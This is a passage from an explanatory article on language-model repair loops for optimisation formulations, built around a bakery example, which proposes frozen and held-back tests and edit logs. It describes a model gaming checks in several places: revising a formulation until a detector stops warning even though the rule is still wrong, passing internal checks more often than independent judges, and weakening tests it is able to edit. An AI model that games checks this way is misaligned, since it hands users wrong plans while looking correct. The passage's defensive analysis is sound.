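The rule does not fully protect correct formulations either. The repairs on MAMO-ComplexLP also broke two of them, although Lian and colleagues argue that the rule guarantees steady improvement. A small change in the objective can still be an error. Each repair is also measured against the last accepted version rather than the original, so three accepted repairs could together raise the objective by 12.5%.

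The larger gap is that the published algorithm applies the guards only to repairs made after a program has returned a feasible plan. When a draft is infeasible, the language model regenerates the code with neither guard. In the bakery example, the language model could delete the loaf minimum, and the new code would return a profit of 250. ReLoop would then use 250 as its baseline, and a later repair that restored the correct profit of 225 would exceed the limit.

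The direction of the change in profit would be a better guide than its size. Adding a constraint to a formulation that maximises profit can never raise the optimal profit. If a repair is meant to restore a missing constraint, a system could therefore accept a fall of any size and reject any rise. Nobody appears to have tested this check. It would also accept an invented constraint, so the system would still need to compare the repair with the problem text.

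### What happens when a detector joins the loop

A developer might put a good detector of wrong formulations inside the repair loop and have the language model revise the formulation until the detector finds nothing. The detector then becomes another check that a formulation can pass without being correct.

This example uses 100 failing drafts and the rates used earlier, where one in five repairs that satisfy the solver is correct. It assumes that the detector misses a fifth of the wrong formulations and flags a tenth of the correct ones.

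| Use of the detector | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the loop has finished | 18 | 16 | 66 |
| Inside the loop, until it accepts every draft | 53 | 47 | 0 |

In both cases, about 53% of the accepted formulations are correct. The second arrangement produces more correct formulations but also three times as many silent failures, and no warnings remain to help a person find them.

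The example assumes that the detector misses the same share in every round. In practice, the language model uses the detector's messages to decide what to change, so it may remove the warning without correcting the error. For instance, a repair could limit cakes to half the *minimum* number of loaves instead of half the number baked. The bakery could then make at most 15 cakes, for a profit of 215. ReLoop's perturbation test would reduce the 0.5 to 0.005, and the profit would fall by 6.9%. Because this change exceeds 5%, the warning would disappear even though the rule would still be wrong.

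This explanation fits the Lean experiment by Hirtz and colleagues, where revisions passed the internal check far more often than they passed the independent judge. The method with separate diagnosis, repair and review in the table above may be another example. It revised the output up to three times, stopping if it passed review, and broke 30 correct outputs. However, some of the broken versions may never have passed review, because the method kept the last version either way.

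OPT-Kraken also includes a detector and an audit in its procedure, but it allows at most one local repair for each fault. The language model therefore has few chances to produce a version that the audit wrongly accepts.

### Tests that the repairing model cannot change

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use separate AI agents to write tests and repair software. The first agent writes a test based on a bug report and the faulty code. A control program confirms that the faulty code fails the test, then freezes the test. The second agent repairs the code and receives the test results, but cannot edit the test. It can revise its first attempt up to five times, and may submit a repair that fails the test if it assesses the test as wrong.

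Tao and colleagues evaluated this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, where hidden official tests determine whether each repair is correct. Both agents used the language model Qwen-3.5-35B, with or without special training. In the table, a test is reliable if the faulty code fails it and the official repair passes it.

| Source of the tests | Reliable tests | Bugs fixed, untrained repair agent | Bugs fixed, trained repair agent |
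|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Repairs were worse with poor tests than with no tests, even though the repair agent could not alter the tests. Good tests helped both versions of the agent. In optimisation, the equivalent of a poor test would be a requirement list with the cake rule reversed. Every correct repair would then fail, and the loop would push the formulation towards the wrong rule.

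These comparisons vary the source of the tests, not whether the repair agent can edit them, so they are more direct evidence for the value of good tests than for the value of freezing them. The argument for freezing is still sound, since an agent that can edit its test can pass by weakening it. The drawback, as Tao and colleagues note, is that errors in a frozen test cannot be corrected during the repair.

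Tao and colleagues warn that the two agents, though separate, can misread the bug report in the same way. If a bug appears only with an empty list, for example, both agents may consider only non-empty lists, so the repair passes the test but leaves the bug in place. The generated tests can also miss some of the required behaviours. On SWE-bench Pro, whose bug reports tend to involve more of these behaviours, tests written by GPT-5.6 raised its own success rate from 61.6% to only 62.3%, while the official tests raised it to 73.4%.

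An optimisation system would also need another way to check its tests. An infeasible draft allows no plans, so the system cannot use it to see whether a test would catch a plan that breaks a rule. Once a formulation has passed, the system could instead use mutation testing, deleting one constraint at a time and checking whether the tests detect the change.

### A procedure for controlled repair

These methods can be combined into one procedure. Researchers have tested some of its steps, but no study appears to have tested the whole.

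| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List the requirements and data before drafting, and have the user check the list | Wu and colleagues tested automatic lists made without sight of the draft; the user's check is a proposal |
| Write tests from the list and freeze them | Tao and colleagues tested this for software; its use in optimisation is a proposal |
| Limit each repair to the parts that the evidence covers, and audit it before acceptance | Wu and colleagues tested this for optimisation |
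| Log every edit beside the requirement that justifies it | OPT-Kraken's contracts record this for local edits; showing the log to users is a proposal |
| Hold some tests back until the loop has finished | Zhao and colleagues used hidden tests to measure software agents; their use here is a proposal |
| Report everything that remains unresolved | OPT-Kraken uses an "unresolved" label internally; a report to the user is a proposal |

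The list comes before the draft because a draft can influence how a language model reads the text. A model that has just written "at least two cakes per loaf" may find the same rule when it rereads the sentence. Li and Hai also point out that a list is short and structured, so a system can produce several versions and keep the entries that most of them share. Voting does not remove a misreading that all the versions share, so the user should still check the list.

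An entry in the log would contain the old constraint, the new one and the sentence behind the change:

```
requirement 3   "at most half as many cakes as loaves"
before          x ≤ 0.5y
after           y ≤ 0.5x
reason          the two variables were swapped
```

A deleted constraint would need an explanation of why no requirement depends on it, and a changed number would need a source in the text or a decision by the user. An ordinary program can produce the "before" and "after" lines by comparing the two versions, so the log would include edits missing from the language model's own description. The log should also cover repairs of coding errors, which can also drop constraints.

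The held-back tests should differ from those in the loop. Suppose the loop checks the three bakery rules and confirms that last week's plan of 50 loaves and 25 cakes is still allowed. A formulation that permits only that plan would pass every test. A held-back plan of 60 loaves and 20 cakes, which also obeys the rules, would expose the error. Other held-back tests could use different prices or oven hours to check constraints that don't affect today's plan.

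These tests should run once, after the last repair. If a formulation fails, the result should go to a person. Sending it back to the language model would turn the hidden test into a visible one, and the developer would need new tests to measure the next version. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden tests shows why this matters. A company that handles many problems can also use the failure rate to estimate how often wrong formulations get through. Thirty passes in a row would be encouraging, but would still happen about 4% of the time if one formulation in ten failed such tests.

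The final report should list untested requirements, ambiguous sentences, unresolved warnings and repairs that the audit rejected. If any of these could change the plan, the system should mark the plan as provisional, even when the solver's status is "optimal". For the bakery, the report might show that the formulation enforces the oven limit and the loaf minimum but that the cake rule is still in doubt. The owner could then settle the question before anyone bakes 35 cakes.
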